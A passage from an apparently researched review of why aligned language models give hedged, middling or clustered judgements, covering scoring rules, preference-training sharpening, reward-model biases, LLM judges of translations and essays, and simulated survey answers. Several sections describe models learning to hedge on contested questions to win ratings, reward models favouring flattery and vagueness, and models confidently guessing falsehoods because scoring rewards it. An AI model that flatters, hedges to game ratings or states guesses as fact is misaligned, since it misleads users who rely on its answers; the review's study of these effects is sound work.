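| Confident and right | 4 | 4 |
| Hedged and right | 3 | 3 |
| No answer | 2 | 2 |
| Hedged and wrong | 1 | 1 |
| Confident and wrong | 0 | −4 |

Let *p* be the probability that the model's answer is right. With equal steps, a confident answer earns 4*p* points on average, a hedged one 1 + 2*p*, and no answer 2. A confident answer is best when *p* is above 0.5 and no answer is best when it is below, so hedging is never the best choice. With the heavy penalty, a confident answer earns only 8*p* − 4, so hedging is best when *p* is between 0.5 and about 0.83. A model trained on such ratings would learn to hedge in that range and to give no answer below it.

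On a contested question, raters may count an answer as right just because they agree with it. If raters split evenly, a firm answer averages 0 points under the heavy penalty, while a hedged or neutral one earns 2. A model could therefore learn to call such questions debatable even if no developer wrote a rule telling it to.

Disagreement between raters can have the same effect even if most of them like firm answers. *Sample What You Say* (2026) notes that preference learning implicitly combines annotators' differing preferences. Suppose that, of 100 raters, 40 like the answer "yes" best, 40 like "no" best and 20 like a balanced answer best, and that the first two groups both rank the balanced answer second. In paired comparisons, the balanced answer beats both "yes" and "no" by 60 votes to 40. A reward model trained on these votes will give the highest score to the answer that only 20 raters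 liked best.

There is some evidence that reward models favour vague replies. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models, which predict people's choices between two replies, for five biases: length, heavy structure, jargon, vagueness and flattery. The models favoured all five, and their preferences differed considerably from people's. Extra training on contrasting pairs of replies reduced the problem, which supports the view that the training data had caused it. But because the models' preferences differed from people's, the result is poor evidence that raters want vague answers. It suggests that a reward model can exaggerate a weak pattern in its data.

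### Raters and expressions of uncertainty

The most direct test of raters' attitudes suggests that they prefer confident answers to cautious ones. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied phrases that weaken a claim, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's", and phrases that strengthen it, such as "I'm certain it's". They put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic between June and November 2023.

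When the prompt only asked the question, about 5% of the answers contained a strengthening or weakening phrase. When the prompt also asked for reasoning or a statement of certainty, 20% contained a strengthening phrase and 14% a weakening one. Answers with weakening phrases were right less often than answers with strengthening phrases (32% compared with 53%), but nearly half of the answers that sounded certain were still wrong.

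To find out where this confidence came from, Zhou and colleagues compared models at different stages of training. OpenAI's GPT-3 base model and the version trained only on example replies used more weakening phrases than strengthening ones, while the version trained on human preferences used more strengthening phrases. Meta's Llama 2 changed in the same way between its base and chat versions. If preference training mainly taught verbal hedging, it should have increased the share of weakening phrases instead.

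The researchers then found that, across four sets of preference data, weakening phrases appeared in 4.47% of the replies that won a comparison and 5.02% of those that lost. For strengthening phrases, the figures were 2.72% and 2.95%. Raters therefore seem to prefer plain statements to either kind of phrase, and to dislike weakening phrases more than strengthening ones.

These differences are small and may not mean that raters dislike doubt. Uncertain answers are wrong more often, so raters who cared only about accuracy would also reject more of them. A cleaner test would compare replies that differ only in the phrase expressing uncertainty.

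Zhou and colleagues came closer to that with a public reward model trained on the same collections. They had it score replies to questions about capital cities, with each reply consisting only of an opening phrase. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, those expressing certainty 0.82, and those expressing uncertainty −1.86. The replies contained no answers, so accuracy could not affect the scores. But few real replies stop at "I think it's", and a reward model may give unreliable scores to text unlike its training data.

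The two results about vagueness and doubt can both be true. "Several factors shape the outcome, and each deserves attention" expresses no doubt, yet it commits the writer to nothing. "I think it's Nouakchott, but I'm not sure" expresses doubt and gives an answer that someone can check. Training could encourage the first kind of sentence and discourage the second. The model would then appear more confident when measured by counts of words such as "maybe", even though its conclusions had become less informative.

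User feedback has also pushed at least one developer to cut back on caveats. In its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI said that its March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing" in response to user feedback. Users evidently disliked some of the caution and some of the overconfidence in earlier models.

### How preference training sharpens probabilities

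Preference training could also narrow a model's replies without any rater caring about caution. Write *p*₀(*y*) for the probability that the model gave reply *y* before this training, *r*(*y*) for the reward model's score and *p*(*y*) for the new probability. Training usually tries to maximise

Σ *p*(*y*) *r*(*y*) − β Σ *p*(*y*) ln(*p*(*y*) / *p*₀(*y*))

The first sum is the average reward. The second measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and the constant β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Without the penalty, the model would put all its probability on whatever the reward model scored highest, including strange text that scored well because of the reward model's mistakes.

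The best possible solution is

*p*\*(*y*) = *p*₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for the reward, which gives *r*(*y*) = β ln(*p*\*(*y*)/*p*₀(*y*)) + β ln *Z*. Putting this into the quantity to be maximised turns it into

β ln *Z* − β Σ *p*(*y*) ln(*p*(*y*) / *p*\*(*y*))

The first term does not depend on *p*. The sum in the second term is never negative and is zero only when *p* equals *p*\*, so the maximum is at *p*\*.

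The exponential can turn raters' mild preference for an answer into a model that gives that answer almost every time. In the example with 100 raters, the balanced answer beat each firm answer by 60 votes to 40. Under the standard formula for turning votes into rewards, the balanced answer's reward is higher than either firm answer's by ln(60/40), or about 0.405. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the balanced answer over either firm one by exp(0.405/0.1), or about 58. A model that initially gave each of the three answers a third of the time would end up giving the balanced one 97% of the time.

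Raters may systematically prefer familiar, typical text to novel alternatives, a tendency that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls typicality bias. The idea comes from *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), by Jiayi Zhang and others, who examined existing preference data. Among replies that people had marked as equally correct, raters tended to prefer the one to which a base model assigned a higher probability.

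In the formula, a typicality bias adds α ln *p*₀(*y*) to the reward, where α is the strength of the bias. If *q*(*y*) is the part of the reward that reflects quality, the solution becomes proportional to

*p*₀(*y*)^(1 + α/β) × exp(*q*(*y*)/β)

When several replies are equally good, the second factor is the same for all of them, so training raises their old probabilities to a power greater than 1. If α is twice β, the power is 3. The table shows the result of applying this to a model's probabilities for five scores and rescaling them to add up to 1.

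| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| After | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.06 |

The chance of a 1 or a 5 falls from 25% to 8%. An evaluator who drew scores from this model would get few at either end of the scale, even though nobody had rewarded moderation.

### What sharpening can and cannot explain

The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how alignment often concentrates probability on a narrow set of preferred responses, which reduces variety. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that aligned models asked to choose at random among equally likely options gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. On some questions, one option was over a million times as probable as another. A comparison with base models indicated that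 alignment had caused the narrowing.

Researchers disagree about which stage of training makes models' answers less varied. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which training on example replies preserved variety, but direct preference optimization, which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, reduced it. After alignment, 40 to 79% of the questions in a truthfulness test each got answers that all meant the same thing. *Sample What You Say*, by contrast, cites a finding that variety falls further at every stage after base training.

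Training on example replies can cause some repetition by itself. Hamilton and Mimno, also cited in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, traced one model's tendency to write stories about lighthouses and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Similarly, a model judge could give 4s most often because its training data contained a great many example gradings of 4, even if no rater preferred familiar text.

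Sharpening is also a poor explanation for central tendency, because it strengthens whichever score was already most likely, whether that is a 3 or a 5. If the probabilities of scores 1 to 5 start at 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.40, cubing them and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises the probability of a 5 to 0.67.

Sharpening raises probabilities to a power, which does not change their order, so an evaluator who always takes the most probable score will get the same score as before. Many of the compressed results described earlier came from judges used in roughly this way, so sharpening alone cannot explain them.

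Sharpening can even increase the difference between two essays. Suppose the essay in the table is compared with a better one, whose probabilities for scores 1 to 5 are 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.25. The probability-weighted average scores are 3.15 and 3.55. Cubing the probabilities raises these averages to 3.22 and 3.88, which widens the gap from 0.40 to 0.66. The sharpened model gives the same essay the same score more often, but it also distinguishes the two essays more clearly. Scores for different essays bunch together only if the model already favoured the same score for most of them.

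Another gap in the argument is that raters mostly compare replies to ordinary requests and seldom choose between "Score: 3" and "Score: 5". Their preference for familiar prose may shape how a model writes without much affecting how it grades, so the effect on scores needs its own test.

### Base and aligned judges compared

Sato and colleagues published the main test of this kind in January 2026. They compared the base and aligned versions of four open models: Google's Gemma, Mistral, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2. Each model has 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). Both versions rated 1,000 translations in each of seven language pairs from 0 to 9, with human scores for reference. Each version rated every translation ten times. The researchers discarded non-numeric answers, changed numbers outside the range to 0 or 9, whichever was closer, and averaged the resulting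 scores.

The base models' scores were fairly spread out, while the aligned models' scores clustered around 8. Sato and colleagues conclude that alignment increases this clustering, which they measure by kurtosis. The table, compiled from their published results, shows how often kurtosis and the correlation with the human scores each rose after alignment.

| Model | Kurtosis, English to German (base → aligned) | Kurtosis rose | Correlation rose |
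|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.27 → 128.17 | 7 of 7 pairs | 3 of 7 pairs |
| Mistral | 0.41 → 52.92 | 5 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Llama 3 | 2.53 → 21.05 | 2 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Qwen 2 | 0.53 → 4.21 | 1 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

The paper also prints Qwen's aligned figure as 21.05 in one place, probably by mistake, since that is Llama's figure. Either way, English to German is the most extreme case. Across all the translations, kurtosis rose in only 15 of 28 comparisons, and for Llama and Qwen it usually fell.

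Translations from Nepali and Sinhala into English were the clearest exceptions. Kurtosis rose only for Gemma, to 0.45 for Nepali and 1.97 for Sinhala, and the aligned models' scores did not pile up on one value. Sato and colleagues suggest that alignment data contain little Nepali or Sinhala, so alignment would affect scoring less in those languages. But alignment also spread out Llama's scores on translations from Romanian, where kurtosis fell from 0.56 to −1.45 and correlation with the human scores rose from 0.57 to 0.77.

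One of the researchers' two other tasks supports their conclusion better. When the same models rated corrections of grammatical errors in three collections, one English and two Japanese, kurtosis rose in all twelve comparisons. The correlation with human ratings also rose in eight of them, so more clustering did not always mean worse judging. Across models and data sets, though, higher kurtosis went with lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.60 for both translations and grammar corrections.

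Sato and colleagues caution that the base models may look unbiased because they follow instructions poorly and give partly random scores. Averaging the scores makes this problem worse. If a model picked each score from 0 to 9 at random, its averages over ten ratings would form roughly a bell curve around 4.5, with an excess kurtosis of about −0.1. By this measure it would look almost free of clustering, although its scores would be worthless. The real base models did better, since most of their scores correlated with the human ones, but a kurtosis near zero is not evidence that a model used the scale well before alignment.

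Some of the clustering of scores may also have been justified. The human scores for English to German were the most peaked of the seven sets, and a good judge should reproduce that. Aligned Llama, Qwen and Mistral also tended to give their most common score more often to more fluent translations, which often deserve similar marks, although the correlations were weak (0.19 to 0.31 in absolute value). This does not justify Gemma's clustering, because its English-to-German scores had a correlation of only 0.08 with the human ones.

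Even where alignment clearly increased clustering, the most common score was 8, which looks more like praise than caution. A grader who wanted to avoid commitment on a scale from 0 to 9 would give 4s and 5s. Training that rewards flattery could produce the 8s, and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found a bias towards flattery in preference models. Example gradings with many high marks could also produce them. Both explanations involve training, but neither involves a reward for caution.

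The test also cannot show which part of alignment matters. The aligned models had learned from example replies and, in some cases, from preferences, and their developers have not published all the data or methods. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to score the same model after each training stage, and ideally compare versions whose preference data differed only in how raters treated firm verdicts. The four models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026.

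### Confident guesses

Assistants that have gone through alignment training differ widely in how often they guess when they do not know something, so the training does not have a single effect on caution. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, set to maximum effort, guessed on 59% of the factual questions it could not answer correctly. A month earlier, the firm had measured a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

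A scoring rule can explain frequent guessing, just as a different rule explained hedging. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average and a blank earns none, so guessing is better however small *p* is. Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI made this argument in 2025 to explain why models state falsehoods so readily. Much of the later training for reasoning rewards correct final answers in mathematics and programming, where a hedge earns nothing unless the developer gives it some credit.

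These results concern facts, and a model could guess freely about dates while staying neutral about abortion, so they do not rule out an effect of developers' rules on political answers. They do count against the broader idea that alignment makes models cautious in general. Alignment could explain middling scores for essays and clock drawings only if that broader idea were true.

### Hedged forecasts

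Forecasts can also be checked for hedging, because later events show whether the probabilities were too cautious. If a model gives each of 100 events a 70% chance, its forecasts were too cautious if 90 of them happen and overconfident if only 50 do.

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) suggests that safety training had taught GPT-4 to hedge. The researchers built a system on GPT-4 that searched for news and estimated the probability of future events. It compared best with human forecasters when they were unsure, and did worse when they were nearly certain, because it seldom gave probabilities close to zero. The researchers did not test their hypothesis by comparing the model with its base version. If the system's search had missed a decisive piece of news, that would also have kept its estimate too close to 50%.

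Later results are mixed. The AIA Forecaster, a system that the investment firm Bridgewater described in late 2025, still moves its models' probabilities away from 50% to correct for hedging. It also combines several forecasts for each question, and averaging forecasts based on different information tends to produce a probability that is too moderate, even if no single forecast is. *KalshiBench* (Nel, 2025) tested five leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on 300 questions from a prediction market and found that all five made the opposite error, overconfidence. Their developers had trained all of them for safety, so if such training does push forecasts towards 50%, other influences can outweigh it.

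## Models repeat mainstream opinion and human rating habits

Preference training can strengthen whichever answer a model already favours, but it does not explain why the model favoured it. An obvious source of the initial preference is the text the model was trained to continue. People wrote most of it, so the model should pick up their opinions and habits.

This explanation combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that a model trained on text from many people gives the most common or the average opinion and leaves out the others. The second is that people avoid low grades and mostly give ratings near the middle of the scale, so a model trained on their reviews and appraisals does the same.

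### Averaging opinions and repeating the majority

Suppose 100 people rate their support for banning cars from a town centre, from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour).

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 52 |

The average is 3.28, so a model that reported the rounded average would answer 3, as four people did. A model that reported the most likely answer would say 5 every time, although 48 people answered something else. Both models leave out the 38 firm opponents, but an answer of 3 seems undecided and an answer of 5 seems sure, so only averaging produces a middle-of-the-road answer here.

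Learning to predict text does not in itself cause either error. For each word, this training gives the model a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it had assigned to the word that came next. If a share *q*ᵢ of people give answer *i* and the model assigns it probability *p*ᵢ, the average penalty is

−Σ *q*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

This is smallest when every *p*ᵢ equals *q*ᵢ, so a perfect predictor would put 0.52 on "5" and 0.38 on "1". Random draws from it would reproduce the town's split.

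The majority error appears when an evaluator takes only the most probable answer, or when later training concentrates the probabilities. An evaluator can also cause averaging by using the probability-weighted score, which helps to tell two similar essays apart but gives this divided town a middling 3.28. Averaging can also happen when a model cannot tell groups of people apart and predicts something close to the national average for all of them.

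Researchers have found both averaging and the majority error in simulated surveys. In *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (2025), models made the averaging error by overestimating concern about the climate among the least concerned groups and underestimating it among the most concerned. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) reports the majority error, in which models consistently overestimated how common the main opinion was within a subgroup and underrepresented or left out minority views. A model can make both errors at once by placing the groups too close together and making the members of each group too alike.

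### Knowing about a minority without speaking for it

A model may leave out minority views when it answers as a member of a group, even though it includes them when it estimates how the group would answer. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, tested three open models on questions from the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions. They told each model to answer as a typical member of a group and recorded the probability it gave each option. They also asked each model to write what percentage of the group would choose each option.

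The researchers measured the spread of answers by entropy, which is 0 when all answers fall on one option and rises as they spread out. Human answers had an average entropy of 0.766. The percentages the models wrote down were slightly more spread out, at 0.83 to 0.87, while the probabilities behind the models' own answers were far more concentrated, at 0.17 to 0.51.

The models therefore had enough information about disagreement, but they did not simply repeat their estimates of the majority view. On 37% of the questions, a model's most probable answer differed from the option it had estimated to be most popular. Neither the answer nor the estimate was clearly better at identifying the option that people chose most.

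The prompt may cause part of the concentration, since a model asked to answer as a typical member of a group can sensibly give the group's most common answer. The percentages that models write may also suggest more knowledge than the models have. With no instruction about a group, OLMo-3.1-32B's percentages matched Mongolia's answers more closely than those of all but one other country or region, although its training data contained almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly over the options, so a guess of nearly equal percentages would match them well.

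Minority views can also disappear from a model's output when they are present in its input. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested models on summarising people's opinions about public questions, and asked participants whether they thought their own view differed from most people's. Every model's summaries represented the self-described minority less well than other participants. The researchers point to how few minority responses there were on the question about tariffs. A short summary has to leave something out, so this result could occur without a bias learned from training text.

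### Predicting how people will rate a video

In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026), Shrestha, Jiang and colleagues tested whether models could predict individual people's reactions. 673 American adults each watched two short Instagram videos and rated them from 1 to 7 on 17 items about emotion, drama and novelty. The researchers averaged the items into one score per viewing. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Omni the same videos and a profile of each viewer, and asked the models to predict the ratings.

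| | People | Qwen | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.51 | 3.90 | 2.66 |
| Standard deviation | 1.43 | 0.82 | – |
| Correlation with the human scores | – | 0.24 | 0.38 |

Qwen's scores clustered near the middle of the scale. Gemini mainly erred by scoring too low, and it still did so when the researchers reversed the order of the rating options, but it ranked the viewings more accurately than Qwen did. By the identity given earlier, Qwen's calibration slope was only about 0.14 (0.24 × 0.82/1.43). Stretching its scores to match the human spread would raise the slope only to 0.24, so the narrow range contributed less to the low slope than the weak correlation with human ratings did.

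Qwen's scores fell in a narrow range, apparently because it averaged over viewers and gave each video much the same score whoever was watching. When Shrestha and colleagues shuffled the profiles so that each video was paired with the wrong viewer, Qwen's average score barely changed, and its agreement with the human scores fell only from 0.14 to 0.12. Gemini's agreement fell from 0.14 to 0.02.

A model that perfectly predicted each video's average score would also give a narrow range of scores. Agreement among the human viewers was 0.29. If that means 29% of the variance in scores came from the video and the rest from the viewer, perfect predictions would have a standard deviation of 1.43 × √0.29, or 0.77, close to Qwen's 0.82. But they would correlate with individual scores at √0.29, or 0.54, more than twice Qwen's correlation. Qwen's scores had about the right spread for predictions of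 the average viewer's score, but they predicted it poorly.

Both models predicted higher scores for younger viewers, although the human scores did not differ significantly by age, and both understated a real difference between women and men. Some of the errors therefore look more like stereotyping than averaging.

### Keeping what is already there

Repeating mainstream opinion could also make a model favour the status quo. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) describes a concern that models trained mainly on historical data repeat established narratives and under-represent more radical answers to environmental problems.

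Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo tested this in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (*Environmental Research Communications*, 2026). ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes one of their pairs of prompts. In the first prompt, a political staffer asks whether to make wind turbines pause during bird migration, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%, and the chatbot advises against the pause. In the second, the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, and the same chatbot advises keeping it.

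The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios on animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality. They varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100% and presented each version once as a new policy and once as an existing one. That made 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots. Another model sorted the 28,800 replies, and one of the researchers checked a sample. The chatbots backed the policy about 70% of the time when it already existed and about 34% when it was new. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation, and two newer models from 2026 behaved the same way.

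DeWeerdt's *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (2026) supports its headline with the statement that models were 7.5 times more likely to advise staying the course. This figure is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the share of replies in favour divided by the share not in favour. The share in favour itself roughly doubled. The overall percentages imply an odds ratio of about 4.5, so the 7.5 presumably comes from a statistical model that compares versions of the same scenario.

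The results were weaker outside policy, with no strong sign of the bias in recipes or home heating. According to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), chatbots recommended electric cars more often to users in Norway than to users in Canada, which suggests that their advice reflects local habits. But in both countries they recommended electric cars less often than people were already buying them. A model that only repeated what most people do would give the same advice to every Norwegian, so this result needs a more specific explanation, such as training text that predates current sales.

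People show a status quo bias too. In an Irish experiment, *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), participants gave a town layout that favoured walking and cycling a lower rating when it was planned than when it was already in place. The chatbots could have learned this bias from people, but they may not reproduce it accurately. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that models endorsed inaction more often than people did and, unlike people, leaned towards answering "no" however the question was worded.

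That second habit could explain some of the Waterloo result. A model that tends to answer "no" will reject both a new pause for wind turbines and the repeal of an old one. Each scenario came in two phrasings, which may have reduced this problem. It can also be reasonable to treat the cases differently, because an existing policy has already been approved once and repealing it has its own drawbacks.

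Preferring existing policy is different from refusing to decide. The chatbot in the wind turbine example gave definite advice both times.

### Similar replies from different models

If models learn mainstream answers from much the same text, different models should give similar replies. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 real requests with many possible good answers. They tested more than 70 models on 100 of these requests, collecting 50 replies from each model to each request, and measured how similar two replies were in meaning on a scale where identical texts score 1. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's replies to a request was above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the replies seemed to form two groups, one comparing time to a river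 and the other to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that Jiang and colleagues had used replies to unrelated requests as their baseline, since such replies naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared replies that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and found that 20 to 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same question. Pairs in the original study still passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

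The reply also corrected the description of the metaphors. In a new test with 15 models, 80.5% of responses compared time to a river and 13.6% to a weaver, while many other comparisons appeared less often. A response could contain several comparisons. In the original study's responses, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

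Majority-picking would produce one dominant answer with a long tail if the sampling left a little room for other answers. But neither group of researchers collected metaphors from people. Time as a river is an old comparison, and perhaps most people would choose it too. The results therefore show that models often agree with each other, but not that they exaggerate a human preference.

Jiang and colleagues also studied how models judge such replies. They had 25 people rate each of 750 replies from 1 to 5, then compared the average ratings with scores from LLM judges and reward models. The models' scores matched the human averages less well when replies were similar in quality or divided the raters. The researchers conclude that current judges apply a single standard of quality and give different scores to replies that people like equally on average.

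Some of that drop is a statistical effect. Correlations fall whenever the items become more alike, even if the judge does not change. Suppose a judge correlates with people at *r* = 0.5, and an evaluator keeps only replies whose human ratings have half the original spread (*u* = 0.5). If the judge's random errors stay the same size, the new correlation is

*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²) = 0.25 / √0.8125 ≈ 0.28

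The judge is exactly as good as before. The same problem affects the divided replies if their average ratings are closer together. If the conclusion still holds, it is evidence that the judges are too decisive, because they distinguish between replies that people consider equally good.

### Are models biased towards conventional research?

A model that has absorbed mainstream opinion might also give lower scores to unusual research. In *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, Thelwall (2026) had GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemma 3 27B score 73,489 articles from fifteen health and life science journals on the REF's four-point scale. He averaged five scores per article and looked for words more common in the titles and abstracts of the higher-scoring half.

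GPT-OSS tended to give higher scores to papers that mentioned viruses, genes, cells or mice, and lower scores to those that mentioned questionnaires, patients, hospitals or students. The strongest pattern was stylistic, with the word "we" appearing in 55.5% of the higher-scoring half of papers and 39.1% of the lower-scoring half. Many of these differences also appeared within individual journals, so they do not just reflect better journals publishing different topics.

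The two models mostly agreed. Their average scores for the fifteen journals correlated at 0.93 or more, whether they were given abstracts or full texts. They differed on some subjects, with GPT-OSS giving relatively higher scores to virus research and Gemma to machine learning. Thelwall reasons that at least one model must be biased, since they cannot both be right about the same articles. But he had no expert scores for the articles, so he could not tell whether the patterns common to both sets of scores were biases or correct judgements of quality.

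These results do not fit a simple preference for the conventional. The word "novel" appeared in 12.0% of the higher-scoring half of the articles and 6.1% of the lower half. Articles about Covid-19 were among the lowest-scoring, even though it was an extremely common subject in the years they came from, 2020 to 2023. Routine-sounding work, such as tests of antioxidants in plant extracts, also scored low.

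The models may instead have learned which kinds of research scientists admire. In the UK's 2021 assessment, human experts also tended to give higher scores to articles written in the first person and lower scores to education and qualitative research. Authors also call their own work "novel", and Thelwall's earlier tests suggested that ChatGPT relied heavily on such claims. A paper could therefore score well by calling a familiar idea new. To test for a bias towards convention, researchers would need papers of known quality that differed in how unusual their ideas were.

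### How people rate their colleagues

In published studies of five-point workplace ratings, supervisors rarely used the lowest two grades. They gave most employees the middle grade or the one above it, and far more high grades than low ones. *When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026) collects the rating distributions from these studies. One study surveyed 63 of the 100 largest US companies, and another covered more than 6,000 managers at a multinational firm in Germany and the United States.

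In some firms, ratings mainly clustered in the middle, while in others they mainly skewed high. Some of the high ratings may be accurate, because firms try not to hire or keep people who do their jobs badly. But supervisors may also rate generously because they like the person or want to spare them a loss of pay.

Kusterer and Sliwka isolated the second reason in a 2024 experiment. Online workers typed out text from hard-to-read images. Supervisors saw how a worker had done on one page out of ten and estimated the worker's overall performance from 0 to 100. For the same observed result, supervisors gave ratings 9.7 points higher when the rating determined the worker's pay.

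A model could learn to reproduce this generosity without having any reason to be generous. If its training text contains far more appraisals that end in a 3 or a 4 than in a 1, the model learns to predict a 3 or a 4 even without any information about the employee. Rilke and Sliwka favour an explanation of this kind for the middling and lenient ratings that GPT-5-mini gave to chief executives.

### Do models copy human rating habits?

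The same researchers also gave GPT-5-mini the information that the supervisors had seen, and in some prompts told it that its rating would determine the worker's pay. Telling it about the pay changed its ratings by less than a tenth of a point. The model may have learned the usual distribution of grades, but in this test it did not imitate the human kindness that helps produce that distribution.

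In surveys, people tend to agree with statements whatever their content, an effect that *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) puts at around 10%. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarises two earlier studies that suggest models do not copy such habits. Tjuatja and colleagues tested nine models on 2,578 pairs of questions and found that they generally did not reproduce human response biases. Braun tried almost 38,000 variations of questions and found that models leaned towards "no" in English.

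Other models agree too much, but perhaps for a different reason. In *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as survey respondents, models agreed with reversed statements more than people did. One specialised model averaged 3.86 on "I usually resist new ideas", compared with 1.86 for people. The researchers think the models' trouble with reversed and negated statements explains this better than a general tendency to agree.

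The audit also found that every language model compressed the scale compared with people answering the same questions. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) reports signs that Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large favour middle answers in a European survey. Their answers were closer to those of people who avoided the ends of the scale, but the researchers point out that a model answering at random would show the same pattern.

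Earlier results are also hard to explain as direct copying of human raters. Llama 4 Scout rated rejected conference papers far higher than human reviewers did, and most models called fewer search results irrelevant than human assessors did. Models might instead copy the general habits of product reviews and school reports, which are far more common than relevance labels. This could explain leniency across many tasks, but not why several models marked student essays more harshly than teachers and examiners did.

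### When the majority is firm

Mainstream opinion is often not moderate. Nearly everyone thinks slavery was wrong, and a model that repeats this view gives a firm verdict. Even on divided questions, the most common answer may be at one end of the scale, as in the car ban example.

The models that Radharapu and colleagues tested were nearly always neutral on matters of taste, although most people asked to choose between live and recorded music would probably name a preference. The models may have learned this neutrality from a style of writing rather than from majority opinion. Encyclopedias and news reports often describe both sides of a dispute without choosing, and an assistant that answers in that style will sound balanced even on questions where most people take a side.

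A second objection is that base models learn from the same text as the assistants built on them, so if the text alone caused the narrowing, base models should show it too. In the translation tests by Sato and colleagues, base models' scores were often less clustered than the assistants'. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference in opinions when they compared three pairs of open models on 59 questions about the economy from an American survey. Each pair consisted of a base version and a version with later training.

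The researchers had each model answer many times as a survey participant, in its own words, and used an LLM judge to match the replies to the survey's options. They also asked each model to estimate directly what percentage of people chose each option. The table shows the average error, which is the share of answers that would have to change to match the real distribution.

| Model | Version | Answering as participants | Estimating percentages |
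|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Base | 26% | 24% |
| | After later training | 46% | 21% |
| Olmo-3-7B | Base | 25% | 28% |
| | After later training | 37% | 29% |
| Olmo-3-32B | Base | 27% | 22% |
| | After later training | 43% | 19% |

As participants, the base models were closer to the human answers in every case. But an even split across the four options would have had an error of 27%, and the base models were hardly better than that by this measure. On a second measure, which gives credit for near misses, they beat the even split in 20 of 21 comparisons.

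Base models and models given further training also made different errors about groups such as Democrats and Republicans. Base models understated the differences between groups, showing them at about 70% of their real size, which is a mild form of averaging. Models given further training overstated the differences, showing them at about twice their size in the human data. The further training narrowed the range of answers but pushed the groups apart instead of moving everyone towards the centre.

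Supporters of the learned-habits explanation can accept all this and argue that the two causes work together. Text makes one answer the most likely, and later training makes it more likely still. The table below applies the sharpening described earlier to the divided town and to invented ratings distributed like typical workplace ratings. The sharpening raises each probability to the third power. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

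| Probabilities | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ban, before | 38% | 3% | 4% | 3% | 52% |
| Car ban, after | 28% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 72% |
| Workplace ratings, before | 1% | 4% | 45% | 35% | 15% |
| Workplace ratings, after | 0% | 0% | 66% | 31% | 2% |

For the workplace ratings, the share of 3s and 4s rises from 80% to 97%, similar to the scores of a judge that avoids low grades and mostly gives middling ones. For the car ban, the few middling answers disappear and the majority grows. Human text could therefore explain a model's middling scores where people's own ratings are middling, but on a divided political question the same process would make the model favor the majority view. Its neutrality on such questions must have another source, such as developers' rules or the balanced style of reference works.

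The combined explanation is plausible for scores but needs a direct test. Researchers could count how often each rating appears in a training collection and compare those counts with the scores a base model gives before it has read the item. They could then retrain the model on a more even mixture of ratings and see whether its scores change. The developers of the OLMo models publish their training text, so at least the count and the comparison are possible.

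## A middling score may be the best guess when information is poor

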